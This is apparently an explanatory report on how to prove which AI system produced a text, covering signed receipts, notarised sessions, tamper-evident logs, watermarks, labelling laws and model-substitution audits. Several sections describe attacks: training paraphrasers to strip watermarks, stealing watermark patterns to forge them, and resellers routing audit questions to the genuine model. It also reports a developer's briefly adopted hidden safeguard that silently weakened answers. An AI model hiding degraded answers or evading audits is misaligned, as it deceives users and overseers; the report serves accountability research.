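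Large developers also use signatures, but only the provider can check them. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* explains that when a Gemini model pauses its reasoning to use a tool, Google's API returns an encrypted record of that reasoning. The customer's software has to send the record back unchanged with the next request, and Gemini 3 models reject the request if a required record is missing. Claude's reasoning blocks also carry signatures. On 23 January 2026, signatures from one platform that offered Claude failed on another, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix traffic between Amazon's, Google's and Anthropic's platforms. These signatures protect the company against altered reasoning, but they don't give users evidence they could show a judge.

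Several people have tried to start a common standard by submitting Internet-Drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules. Anyone can submit one, and it lapses after six months unless the author renews it. The drafts on signed outputs are individual submissions, so the IETF has not endorsed them:

| Draft | Date in 2026 | What it would sign |
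| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharif | 31 March | Output, model and, optionally, the request, with links back to the training data |
| *AFiR SPICE Profile* | June | Tool calls and exchanges between agents, among other things |
| *AIR v1* | July | Request, output, model and the state of the hardware |
| Flores | 3 August | Output, model name and time |
| Chueayen | August | A model's decision, with a hash of the request |

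*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) has the widest scope, but that draft was due to expire on 2 October. Flores reissued his draft within days as *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026). It leaves out the request, which is a serious gap for somebody like Starbuck, because a signed "Yes, he did" proves very little without the question. *AI Attestation Receipts* (Chueayen, 2026) gives the best short reason for having receipts: when someone questions an automated decision, the only record of it often comes from the party being questioned. *AIR v1* (2026) adds that proof about a machine's software doesn't show what happened in any particular exchange.

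The drafts disagree about whether any such system is in use. *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026) reported in June that its signatures were in use on live traffic, but Flores wrote in August that he knew of no provider that signed its responses. NanoGPT's documentation is better evidence than either, because it describes particular failures that a customer could reproduce. But none of this shows that a leading developer signs the answers in its own chatbot.

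### Proving a web session without the developer's help

A user might not have to wait for the developer to sign outputs. When a browser connects to a chatbot's website, the two encrypt their messages with a protocol called TLS. The website proves its identity with a digital signature at the start, but it doesn't sign the pages it sends. It protects them with secret keys that it shares with the browser, so the keys can't prove to an outsider that the website sent a particular page.

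TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, solves this by adding a third party, called a notary or verifier. The user's computer and the notary's act together as the browser, and each holds only a share of the secret keys, so neither can forge a message from the website on its own. The user's computer must commit to the data it received before it learns enough to fake any of it. The notary can then sign a statement about that data without reading it, and the user can later reveal the chatbot's answer while hiding passwords and unrelated messages. This looks like an ordinary visit from the website's side, so the developer doesn't need to cooperate.

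In a related approach, the third party relays the encrypted traffic between the user and the website and keeps a record of it. The user later proves what the encrypted data contained. This is usually faster, but it works only if the relay is really connected to the website and nobody can tamper with that connection.

With either approach, a judge has to trust that the notary and the user did not collude, since together they would hold all the keys. A litigant could use a well-known notary, or the opposing party's expert could act as the notary. Joint encryption is also slower than ordinary browsing and uses much more data, so it is impractical to use for every chat.

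Few people would start a notarised session before a chatbot says something harmful, but they could start one afterwards by reopening the conversation from their chat history, if neither they nor the developer had deleted it. That would prove that the developer's website displayed the conversation on the date of the session. It would be far better evidence than a screenshot, and disputes as small as Moffatt seldom need more. It wouldn't help someone whom a chatbot had accused in a conversation on another person's account, and it would show only what the website sent, not which model wrote it or what hidden instructions the model had received.

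### Stolen keys, old keys and missing signatures

A thief who has a developer's private key can even put false dates on forged answers. Sharif limits the damage with three levels of keys. A root key lasts for years in a secure device and signs only the keys below it. Each family of models has its own key, which lasts for months. Short-lived keys sign the answers, and the developer replaces them at least once a month. A thief who got a short-lived key could impersonate one installation of one model until the developer noticed.

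Old receipts become harder to check independently after a developer replaces its key. Under Sharif's draft, a replaced key stays on the public list for a recommended 30 days and then moves to the developer's own archive. Moffatt waited more than a year for a ruling, and by then the judge would have had to ask the company for the key needed to check evidence against that same company. A library or a court could solve this cheaply by keeping copies of every published key.

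A developer could also disown a signed output by revoking the key that signed it. In Flores's draft, marking a key as retired invalidates every signature made with it, and he recommends doing so only after a theft. Sharif likewise tells users to reject anything signed with a revoked key. These rules make sense when software is checking whether to trust an answer it has just received, but in a dispute about last year's answer, they would let the developer invalidate the evidence by announcing that the key was stolen.

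An independent timestamp would prevent this. The user, or their app, sends the receipt's hash to a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the current time. If the developer later reports that a thief took the key in June, a receipt that already existed in March is still good evidence. Timestamps would also help against quantum computers, which could eventually break Ed25519 signatures and, as Sharif notes, the signatures in his draft. He plans to adopt ML-DSA, whose signatures are at least 2,420 bytes long. For ChatGPT's traffic, that would raise the storage for signatures alone from 320 gigabytes a day to about 12 terabytes, which is still affordable.

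Selective signing is harder to deal with. A company could sign harmless answers and leave out those about medicine, elections or named people. Flores would have each provider declare publicly whether it signs everything. If a provider had promised to do so, software would treat any unsigned answer from it as invalid. This works well against an impostor who strips off signatures or sends fake answers. But if the provider itself had failed to sign a damaging answer, the rule would require everyone to treat that answer as somebody else's, which would undermine a complaint against the provider.

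AEX's option of requiring a receipt avoids this, as long as the user's app displays only signed answers. The user then never relies on an answer that the company could disown. But the developer usually writes the app as well, so outsiders would have to test regularly whether it displayed unsigned answers, especially on the subjects where the company had most to lose.

### Why leading developers do not sign

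If signing takes so few resources, the leading developers must have some other reason for not doing it. They don't seem to have stated that reason publicly, so any account of their motives is partly guesswork.

Signing outputs seems unlikely to reduce a developer's sales much overall, although one theory is that it would. A signed answer is worth more to a third party than a copied one, because the third party can check where it came from. A company might buy one signed analysis of a contract and pass it to a hundred others, who would then not need to ask the model themselves. This could happen with a few expensive reports. But people already share unsigned answers freely, most questions are too particular for a stranger's answer to be useful, and a newer model would often give a better one. Signatures might even attract customers, such as businesses that need to show an auditor which system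 reviewed their accounts.

Legal exposure is a more plausible worry. If receipts existed, a company could no longer plead ignorance of its own output, as Google did in Munich, and claimants could prove small cases without expensive discovery. A cautious lawyer would see little reason to volunteer this evidence. But developers seldom win by disputing authenticity. OpenAI won *Walters* without disputing the words, and Google is not accusing Starbuck of forgery. The extra liability would therefore come mostly from claims by people who now give up for lack of proof, and nobody knows how many there are.

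Developers can also reasonably object on privacy grounds. If a thief publishes a user's unsigned chats, the user can at least say they are fake, and a valid signature takes that defence away. A receipt can contain hashes instead of the text, although an outsider might still guess a short request and confirm the guess by hashing it. AEX's nonces make this much harder. A developer could also issue receipts only to users who ask for them, but a missing receipt would then be less informative. Privacy is a good reason to design receipts carefully, but it doesn't explain why no leading developer offers them even as an option.

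Low demand probably explains more. 0G's *Verifiable Execution*, the documentation for a service that sells verified answers, advises that most chat applications don't need to verify each request. Few users expect a dispute when they ask a question, and those who later have one can't get a receipt retroactively. Courts accept screenshots, and journalists have no standard tool for checking signatures, so a developer that started signing now would please very few customers. Nobody has much reason to build the tools until there are receipts to check. Flores designed his checking software to work before any provider signs, hoping to break this cycle.

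Signing would also be more trouble than one would expect from the arithmetic. Anthropic's incident in January disrupted customers even though only the companies that served Claude had to accept the signatures. Public receipts would have to remain valid across all those platforms for years, through every change of key and format, and a failed check on a genuine answer would look like evidence of tampering. A company that expects few customers to ask for receipts, and expects some of those customers to sue it, has good reason to assign its engineers to other work. That could change if a large business customer or a regulator required receipts.

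## Tracing an output that carries no receipt

Someone who finds a false accusation against them pasted into a forum post has no receipt to check. Any receipt the developer issued went to whoever asked the question, and the post may not mention a chatbot. The victim can ask a developer to search its history for the words. If the developer watermarks its text by hiding a statistical pattern in the choice of words, the victim can also ask it to test the post for that pattern. Either method can at best establish authenticity, and the victim first has to guess which developer to ask.

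### Searching the developer's history

*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) describes a perfect search. It relies on a ledger, an append-only list of every prompt a developer's model has received and every response it has produced. A selection rule picks out the parts of each response that count as the developer's. The rule takes the prompt, the response so far and a stretch of text ending at the newest token, and must return yes or no as soon as that stretch is complete. Nothing the model produces afterwards can turn a yes into a no. A string is attributable to the developer if the rule returned yes for it anywhere in the ledger. Attribution involves no probabilities, so two people with the same ledger and rule always agree.

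The simplest rule would count every stretch of text, but users could abuse it. Someone who typed "copy:" followed by a page of *The Hobbit* would put that page into the ledger, and the developer could then claim it. Song and Shahabi therefore require that a string somebody chose in advance almost never become attributable, even if a user tries to plant it. To meet this requirement, a rule must rarely select text the model was already likely to produce.

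This rule makes sense for a claim of ownership, which is how Song and Shahabi understand attribution. A developer that accuses a rival of training on its model's outputs needs text that could hardly have come from anywhere else. But the rule works badly for a victim of defamation. Suppose a model answers "Was Jane Doe ever convicted?" with the same false "Yes, of fraud" in 99 conversations out of 100. The rule would exclude that answer because it is so predictable, yet Doe has far more reason to complain than if the model had invented the conviction once. For complaints, a developer should search for plain matches and keep the prompt with each one, so that an investigator can see whether the user dictated the accusation.

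The search should also allow for small differences, because people shorten and reword what they paste. Krishna and colleagues tested a looser search in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They stored 15 million model outputs, had another model paraphrase some of them, and looked for the stored text closest in meaning. The search found 80 to 97 per cent of the paraphrases and wrongly matched 1 per cent of human-written texts. That is far too many false matches to decide cases automatically, but a person can read the conversation behind each match and compare it with the post.

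Unlike the ledger, a developer's actual records lack deleted chats and anything people generate with downloaded models such as Gemma, and some business services promise to store nothing. Song and Shahabi add that stored transcripts expose the developer to privacy claims, and that a publicly searchable ledger would need constant updating.

### Logs that show tampering

The victim must also trust the answer. A developer that reports no match may have searched badly or deleted the entry after the complaint arrived. A tamper-evident log makes such a deletion hard to hide.

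In the simplest version, the developer links its entries in a chain of hashes, as AEX does with the chunks of one answer. The developer publishes the latest hash every hour, for example, and outsiders keep copies. If it later edits or deletes an entry from March, or inserts a back-dated one, the chain no longer matches the copies. A false time on an entry would also stand out, unless it fell within the hour between two published hashes.

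Checking a chain means recomputing all of it, which is impractical with billions of outputs. Larger logs use a Merkle tree, in which the developer hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single root. Anyone with one entry and the published root needs only one extra hash per level to confirm that the log contains the entry. At five billion outputs a day, a year's log would have about 1.8 trillion entries and 41 levels, so a proof would be about 1,300 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's in the same order. Browsers already rely on such logs, in a system called Certificate Transparency, to expose fraudulent website certificates.

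A dishonest developer could show one version of the log to a court and another to the public. Outsiders can catch this by comparing the roots they have received, and independent organisations can countersign each root.

The hashes can't expose an exchange that the developer never logged, because they connect entries only to one another. If a server answers a question without writing an entry, the log remains consistent. In Certificate Transparency, the operator of a log signs a promise to include each certificate within a fixed time, and anyone who holds the promise can prove that an entry is missing. A signed receipt could contain such a promise, though only the user would hold it.

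It is also harder to prove that a text is missing than that it is present. A developer could prove that an exact text is missing by sorting the tree by the entries' hashes. But that would not rule out a slightly different wording, so a developer's report that it found nothing would still be weak evidence unless someone independent could search the stored text.

### What a watermark test measures

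A watermark needs no stored history. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) introduced a common design. Before each word, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to mark part of the vocabulary, for example half, and slightly raises the probability of the marked words. The selection changes from word to word, so readers don't notice it, but someone with the key can recompute it and count the marked words in a text. Real systems use tokens instead of words.

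Text written without the key should contain about half marked words. Suppose a detector finds 130 in a post of 200 words. The expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07, which gives

z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

By the usual normal approximation, an unwatermarked text would score this high about once in 90,000 times. That is strong evidence when someone already has reason to connect a particular post with a chatbot. A victim who tried the post on 20 developers' detectors would raise the chance of a false alarm to only about 1 in 4,500. The evidence is much weaker for a platform that tests everything, since a billion unwatermarked texts would produce roughly 11,000 false attributions.

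The test is much more reliable on longer texts. If 65 per cent of the words are marked, as in the example, a 400-word text gives a z of 6 and a false-alarm rate of about one in a billion. But in a 20-word text, which is often long enough for an accusation, at least 13 words would be marked by chance about 13 per cent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that whoever wrote the text had no contact with the watermarked model. Song and Shahabi consider this assumption too narrow now that so many people use language models. A person who quotes a chatbot at length in an article may well set off the detector, and the result would not show which sentences the person wrote.

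A digital signature has no comparable error rate. Forging an Ed25519 signature without the private key would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, far beyond any existing computer, and ordinary texts don't end up with valid signatures by chance, however many people check. But a watermark, unlike a signature, can survive some editing.

### How closely a watermark can match the ledger

Song and Shahabi ask whether a watermark could produce the same results as their ledger without anyone storing the ledger. The watermark would have to be undetectable, meaning nobody with realistic computing power could tell the watermarked model from the original. It would also have to be faithful, meaning nobody could find, except with negligible probability, a string for which the detector and the ledger gave different results.

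The watermark that Christ and Gunn proposed in 2024 keeps the model's probabilities but changes how the random choices are made. It treats text as a string of bits. Software would normally draw each bit at random, but here the choice depends partly on a secret code whose bits look random to anyone without the key. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, the output always matches the code. If it gives one value a 90 per cent probability, the output matches the code only 60 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, the match rate falls to 51 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance, so predictable text can carry hardly any watermark.

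Song and Shahabi show that an existing kind of code makes the watermark faithful for an artificial model that produces only coin flips, provided that people test only at the ends of fixed-length blocks. Without that restriction, somebody could watch an output until it was one bit short of counting, guess the bit and be right half the time. After a correct guess, the ledger's answer about the guessed string would change a moment later, but the detector's would not, because it works from a fixed key.

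Ordinary language is harder. The ledger rule for it accepts a block of n bits only if

B = Σ |½ − pⱼ| ≤ βn

where pⱼ is the probability that the model assigned to the j-th bit it produced, and β is a constant below a quarter. A coin flip adds nothing to B and a certain bit adds ½, so the rule excludes blocks that are too predictable. Song and Shahabi prove that the detector will not miss text that this rule attributes to the developer, even after a permitted amount of editing. But they also show that the detector accepts some text it should reject.

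The code must tolerate errors from both predictable words and later editing. Suppose it can tolerate changes to 20 per cent of the bits, and its designers reserve half of that for predictable words. The rule then permits an editor to change 10 per cent. If a user asks the model for random bits, the output uses none of the reserve, so the user can change 15 per cent without losing the watermark. The detector then attributes the altered text to the developer even though the ledger does not.

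For a person accused of a crime, the permitted edits are a bigger problem than the excess. If a model writes a 300-word summary in which Jane Doe was acquitted, someone can change "acquitted" to "convicted" and leave almost all of the watermark intact. The text would still be the developer's under the ledger rule, and a faithful detector would attribute it the same way. Only a search of the stored conversation would find the original sentence, so a developer that watermarks its text has good reason to keep conversation histories too.

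### Removing and forging watermarks

Someone who wants to hide the origin of a text can ask another model to rewrite it. In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2025), Diaa, Aremu and Lukas trained models to paraphrase in ways that remove watermarks. The paraphrases evaded every scheme in the study, including schemes a model had not been trained against, and the training took less than seven hours on one graphics chip. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a text did not come from a particular model. Most people who paste an accusation into a forum won't go to this trouble, but they may well summarise or translate it, which can also remove the watermark. The software that picks a model's words adds the watermark, so a person who downloads the model can usually switch the watermark off.

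A forged watermark is worse for the developer, because it blames the developer for text its model didn't write. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev sent questions to watermarked models, worked out from the answers which words the watermark favoured, and used this to imitate the pattern. For under $50, they could forge or remove leading watermarks more than 80 per cent of the time on average. Someone could use this method to write a libel that the developer's own detector would attribute to its model.

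Developers have some defence against such forgeries. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) found that all the known methods left statistical traces that a second test could reliably detect. But that test only detects imitations of the pattern, so it would not catch a genuine output in which somebody had changed one word.

With most watermark designs, only someone with the secret key can run the detector. The victim has to take the developer's word for the result, unless a court appoints an expert to run the test in confidence. Publishing the key would solve this but would also let anyone forge the watermark. Song and Shahabi analyse a design that anyone can check. The software generates a block of text, signs it, and hides the signature in the next block. A checker recovers the signature from the second block and tests it against the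 first with the developer's public key. Nobody can forge this signature, even with the public key, but the check fails if the first block changes at all. Song and Shahabi conjecture that cryptographers could build a signature that tolerates small edits, and leave this to future work. Nobody knows, either, whether any publicly checkable watermark can resist removal by someone who uses the public key to choose the edits.

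Such a design would help a victim who found a long, exact quotation, since the text would contain its own proof of origin. It would rarely help with a short quotation, because an Ed25519 signature is 512 bits long. If a model's text contains about one bit of entropy per token, hiding the signature would take more than 500 tokens, even without any allowance for errors.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly tried to let people know that content is artificial. A victim also needs to know whose system produced it.

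| Law | Covers plain text? | Names the developer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's AI Transparency Act | No | Yes, in images, video and audio |
| China's labelling measures | Yes, with a visible notice | Only in a file's hidden data |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2), and its code | Yes, though the code exempts text under 200 tokens | Optional, but each developer must offer a detector for its own content |

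California requires the most detail. Its act has applied since 2 August 2026, and an amendment, SB 1000, extended it on 30 September to systems with fewer than a million monthly users. According to the text CalMatters (2026) publishes, developers must include a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio where this is technically feasible. The disclosure gives the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Developers must also offer a free tool for reading the disclosure, and each day of violation can cost them $5,000.

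A second bill, AB 2713, which CalMatters (2026) also reproduces, applies to large online platforms from 1 January 2027. If an item carries information about its origin in a standard format, the platform must show users the name of the system that made it and must not knowingly remove that information. Someone defamed by a fake photograph could then find out which system produced it and quote the identifier in a complaint. California does not require developers to mark text, so the bill would not help someone defamed by a paragraph in this way.

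China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, require a service to put a visible notice at the beginning or end of generated text, or at a suitable point in between. The service must also record its name or code and a content number in the metadata of the files it generates. The visible notice only has to state that AI produced the content, and both labels are lost when someone copies a single sentence into a forum. Users can ask for text without the visible notice, but the service must then keep, for at least six months, a record of who received it. That record is something like a small part of Song and Shahabi's ledger.

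Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as artificial. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, the Commission reports.

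The code requires developers to watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The exemption for shorter text is sensible because watermark tests work badly on it, but it also exempts most one-sentence accusations. The first draft also required developers to log or fingerprint outputs "where necessary", but the final version makes this optional.

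The mark does not have to name anyone. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, the code requires files to carry signed and time-stamped data on whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated, but only encourages fuller details of its origin. However, each developer must provide a detector for its own system's content, so a positive result points to a particular company. By 2 February 2027, developers must also make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a readable signpost in the content. A victim might then no longer have to try each company's detector in turn.

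Victims may not be able to run the test themselves. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code restricts text watermark detection to specialists because the method is less reliable. Freshfields lists journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations among those with guaranteed free access to detectors, so a victim could ask one of them. The code allows users to export a detector's result with a digital signature, a hash and a timestamp. If the signature came from the developer's key, the victim could prove what the detector had reported about the post. The developer could then argue only that the result was a false alarm or that somebody had forged or edited the text.

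## Proving which model answered

A watermark or a signed receipt can link a text to a company, but neither shows which of the company's models wrote it or how the company configured that model. A hospital that pays for an expensive model may want to confirm that a cheaper one didn't answer its questions. A claimant such as Starbuck, who alleges that a model had a built-in bias, needs an expert to test the model that accused him, not its replacement. AEX receipts don't show which model answered, and in other designs that include a model name, the company can sign a false one.

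### Asking the model

Users can't establish which model answered by asking it. *CAPTA* (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each. Of the 250 answers, 20 (8 per cent) named the exact model. Another 56.4 per cent were partly right, mostly because they named only the company or the model family, and 35.6 per cent were wrong. A quarter of all the answers named a different company's model. Models that misstate their maker mostly claim to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, according to *STEMMA* (2026). Models that reason before answering seem to do better. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four such models gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact name.

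A model can learn its name from training, but the training texts also include many conversations with other companies' chatbots. It can also get a name from the system prompt, where a dishonest seller can write "You are GPT-5".

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners, while Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, went to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report, the two have the same weights.

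Most of the extra safeguards were visible to users. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked requests for questions about hacking or dangerous biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train another model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app notified the user.

Anthropic treated requests about building advanced language models differently, with safeguards that would "not be visible to the user", according to the original passage of the card quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic has since replaced that passage. Rather than have Fable 5 pass these requests to another model, Anthropic would make Fable less effective, for example by changing the prompt, adding a steering vector (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction) or attaching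 a small set of extra trained weights. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the launch announcement listed the visible safeguards but left this one out.

Anthropic restricted these requests because it feared helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical barrier would also stop people who ignored the terms. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company later added that it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with American chips and software.

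Anthropic gave a separate reason for keeping the safeguard secret in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could target fewer requests, which let the company release Fable 5 quickly with very few false alarms. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because evaders can use a visible notice to check whether each rewording has got past the classifier.

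Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that users can't report a false alarm they can't see, so the company would lose the complaints that help it correct its classifiers, and it could widen the restriction without anyone noticing. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction itself, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that secrecy creates suspicion far beyond the 0.03 per cent, since anyone who gets a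 strange answer about machine learning may wonder whether the company weakened it.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about hacking and biology already did. For software that uses Claude through the API, the company would block the request and return a reason, unless the customer had chosen automatic fallback, in which case the response would record the switch. Anthropic listed the changes in the card's changelog on 11 June, but a later chapter of the card still describes the first version of the policy as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

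If Anthropic had signed every answer that week, the receipt for a weakened answer would have correctly named Fable 5 as the model that wrote it. To show the weakening, the receipt would have had to include a separate entry for interventions, which a company that wanted to hide them would have left blank. The public knew about the safeguard because Anthropic had disclosed it, and outsiders would have struggled to detect it themselves. It affected 0.03 per cent of traffic, so somebody sending ordinary requests would have needed about 10,000 for a 95 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. A researcher who asked only about training language models would have triggered it much sooner, but would have had no unweakened answer for comparison, since only Anthropic's partners had Mythos 5.

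The visible safeguards also affect test scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent and Fable 5 scored 84.3, because in about a fifth of the attempts a safeguard handed the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. The configuration has also kept changing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended the model on 12 June, after the government's order, and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier for hacking requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that by August, flagged biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5. An answer labelled "Fable 5" can therefore have come from several combinations of models and filters.

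### An audit of unofficial resellers

Anthropic at least described what it was doing, but some companies that resell access to other developers' models disclose almost nothing. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer models such as GPT-5 to people who can't afford the official version or whose country the developer doesn't serve. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

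Between September and December 2025, the team closely tested three popular unofficial services. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, making 24 endpoints, or pairs of service and model. The team gave the official and unofficial versions the same questions with the same settings. The gap in accuracy was widest for Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Google's own service answered 83.82 per cent correctly, while the unofficial ones answered about 37 per cent correctly. The worst was 47.21 percentage points below Google's.

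A researcher who published those answers as Gemini's would have blamed Google for mistakes its own service didn't make. Developers sometimes have good reason to disown an output, and proof of which model answered would help them do it.

### Fingerprinting

Zhang and colleagues used a tool called LLMmap to find out which models the services were running. It sends a model a small set of questions that different models tend to answer differently, converts the answers into a list of numbers, and measures how far that list is from those stored for known models. The closest stored model is likely the one that answered. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83 per cent), the closest match was not the model on sale. For three more, the match was correct, but the distance was over 1.25 times that of the official version.

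The researchers checked the tool on six endpoints they had built, three of them honest. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of the substitutions. At that 3 per cent rate, false alarms would account for less than one of the 11 failures.

The tool's guesses about the replacements are less convincing. Two services' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet both scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, which such a small model could hardly have done. The tool identified another service's "GPT-5 Mini" as the full GPT-5, which costs more, so the seller would have lost money on the swap. These services may have mixed several models or used one that the tool had no record of. The audit is good evidence that many endpoints differed from the official ones, but weaker evidence of which models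 they were running.

Fingerprinting also failed to explain the worst medical results, because Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model on all three services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. If so, the services labeled the model accurately, and the reduced reasoning caused the poor results.

A seller who recognises the test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) includes this evasion among the attacks an auditor should expect. *KBF* (2026) makes it harder by using harmless, replaceable questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. In a trial on 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 potentially profitable substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine controls. With only 16 controls, however, a method with a false-alarm rate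 of 17 per cent would still raise no false alarms about one time in 20.

### Comparing outputs statistically

Model equality testing doesn't try to name the model. It tests whether two endpoints produce the same range of answers, and *Model Equality Testing* (2024) set out the method. An auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to a trusted endpoint and to the suspect one, and collects two sets of answers, x and y. Using a function k that scores how similar two answers are, the auditor calculates

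D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The first two terms compare answers within each set, and the last compares answers across the sets. If the same model wrote both sets, an answer resembles the other set as much as its own, and D is close to zero. To judge whether D is too large, the auditor mixes all the answers, divides them at random into two new sets, calculates D again, and repeats the process many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random divisions give a D as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the endpoints differ.

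Zhang and colleagues ran 66 of these comparisons on the three unofficial services and found a difference in 40. When the prompts were harmful requests, the test flagged Gemini 2.5 Flash on every service, a difference the fingerprint had missed. But the test can't show whether a difference comes from another model, other settings or an added instruction. It was also less sensitive than fingerprinting on the endpoints the team had built, missing 18.67 per cent of the substitutions and raising false alarms 4.67 per cent of the time.

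A seller can make the test less sensitive by using the cheap model for only some of the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test that is better at detecting such mixtures, but it works on models whose weights are public, because the auditor needs a copy to compare with.

The method depends on a trusted endpoint. When the developer itself is the suspect, the auditor cannot trust the official endpoint and can only compare the model's current outputs with its earlier ones. Two recent methods do this cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sends a one-token prompt and records the probabilities returned with a one-token answer. Even small changes to a model shift these probabilities. However, only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned them. *Token-Efficient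 Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied, so that a slight change in the model alters how often each appears. This costs about a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

These checks can show roughly when a model changed, but not how, and someone has to be running them before the dispute starts. They would also miss a safeguard like Fable 5's, which changed the model only for users whose requests it flagged.

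### Running the request again

All these tests measure how an endpoint generally behaves, but a court usually cares about one answer. An expert who had the model's weights, the full input and the random seed could run the request again. Rounding may change the wording even when the model is the same, so the expert needs a way to tell whether a mismatch comes from rounding or from a substituted model.

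*DiFR* (2025) offers one. A common way to pick a token is to add a random number, fixed by the seed, to each candidate's score and take the highest total. The expert follows the recorded answer and, at each token, calculates

Δ = max(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for candidate i, gᵢ is the random number, T is the temperature, and c is the token in the recorded answer. If the company ran the model it named, Δ is zero almost everywhere, and tiny in the few places where rounding decided a near tie. A different or more heavily compressed model produces larger gaps, which add up over a long answer. In tests, the method could also detect a wrong seed or a slightly raised temperature. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the expert already has the whole answer and the model can process all of its tokens at once.

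The expert also has to copy the company's software closely. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of Ollama, a popular program for running models, which skips the random draw when filtering leaves only one candidate token. A checker that made the draw anyway would be one random number ahead from then on, so a genuine answer would look false.

Developers of closed models won't give outsiders the weights, so in practice a court-appointed expert or an evaluator inside the company would have to check which model answered. The provider's log would need to contain the conversation, the seed and the hidden instructions.

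### Keeping retired models

Nobody can re-run a model that its developer has deleted. Developers often replace models within a year or two, which is about as long as a small claim like Moffatt's can take to resolve. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research, users' attachment to particular models and the models' possible welfare, but preserved weights could also serve as evidence.

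Model weights would be cheap to store. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which costs $600 a year to store at $25 per terabyte per month. Keeping software and chips that can run the model would cost more, and each stored copy needs protection from theft.

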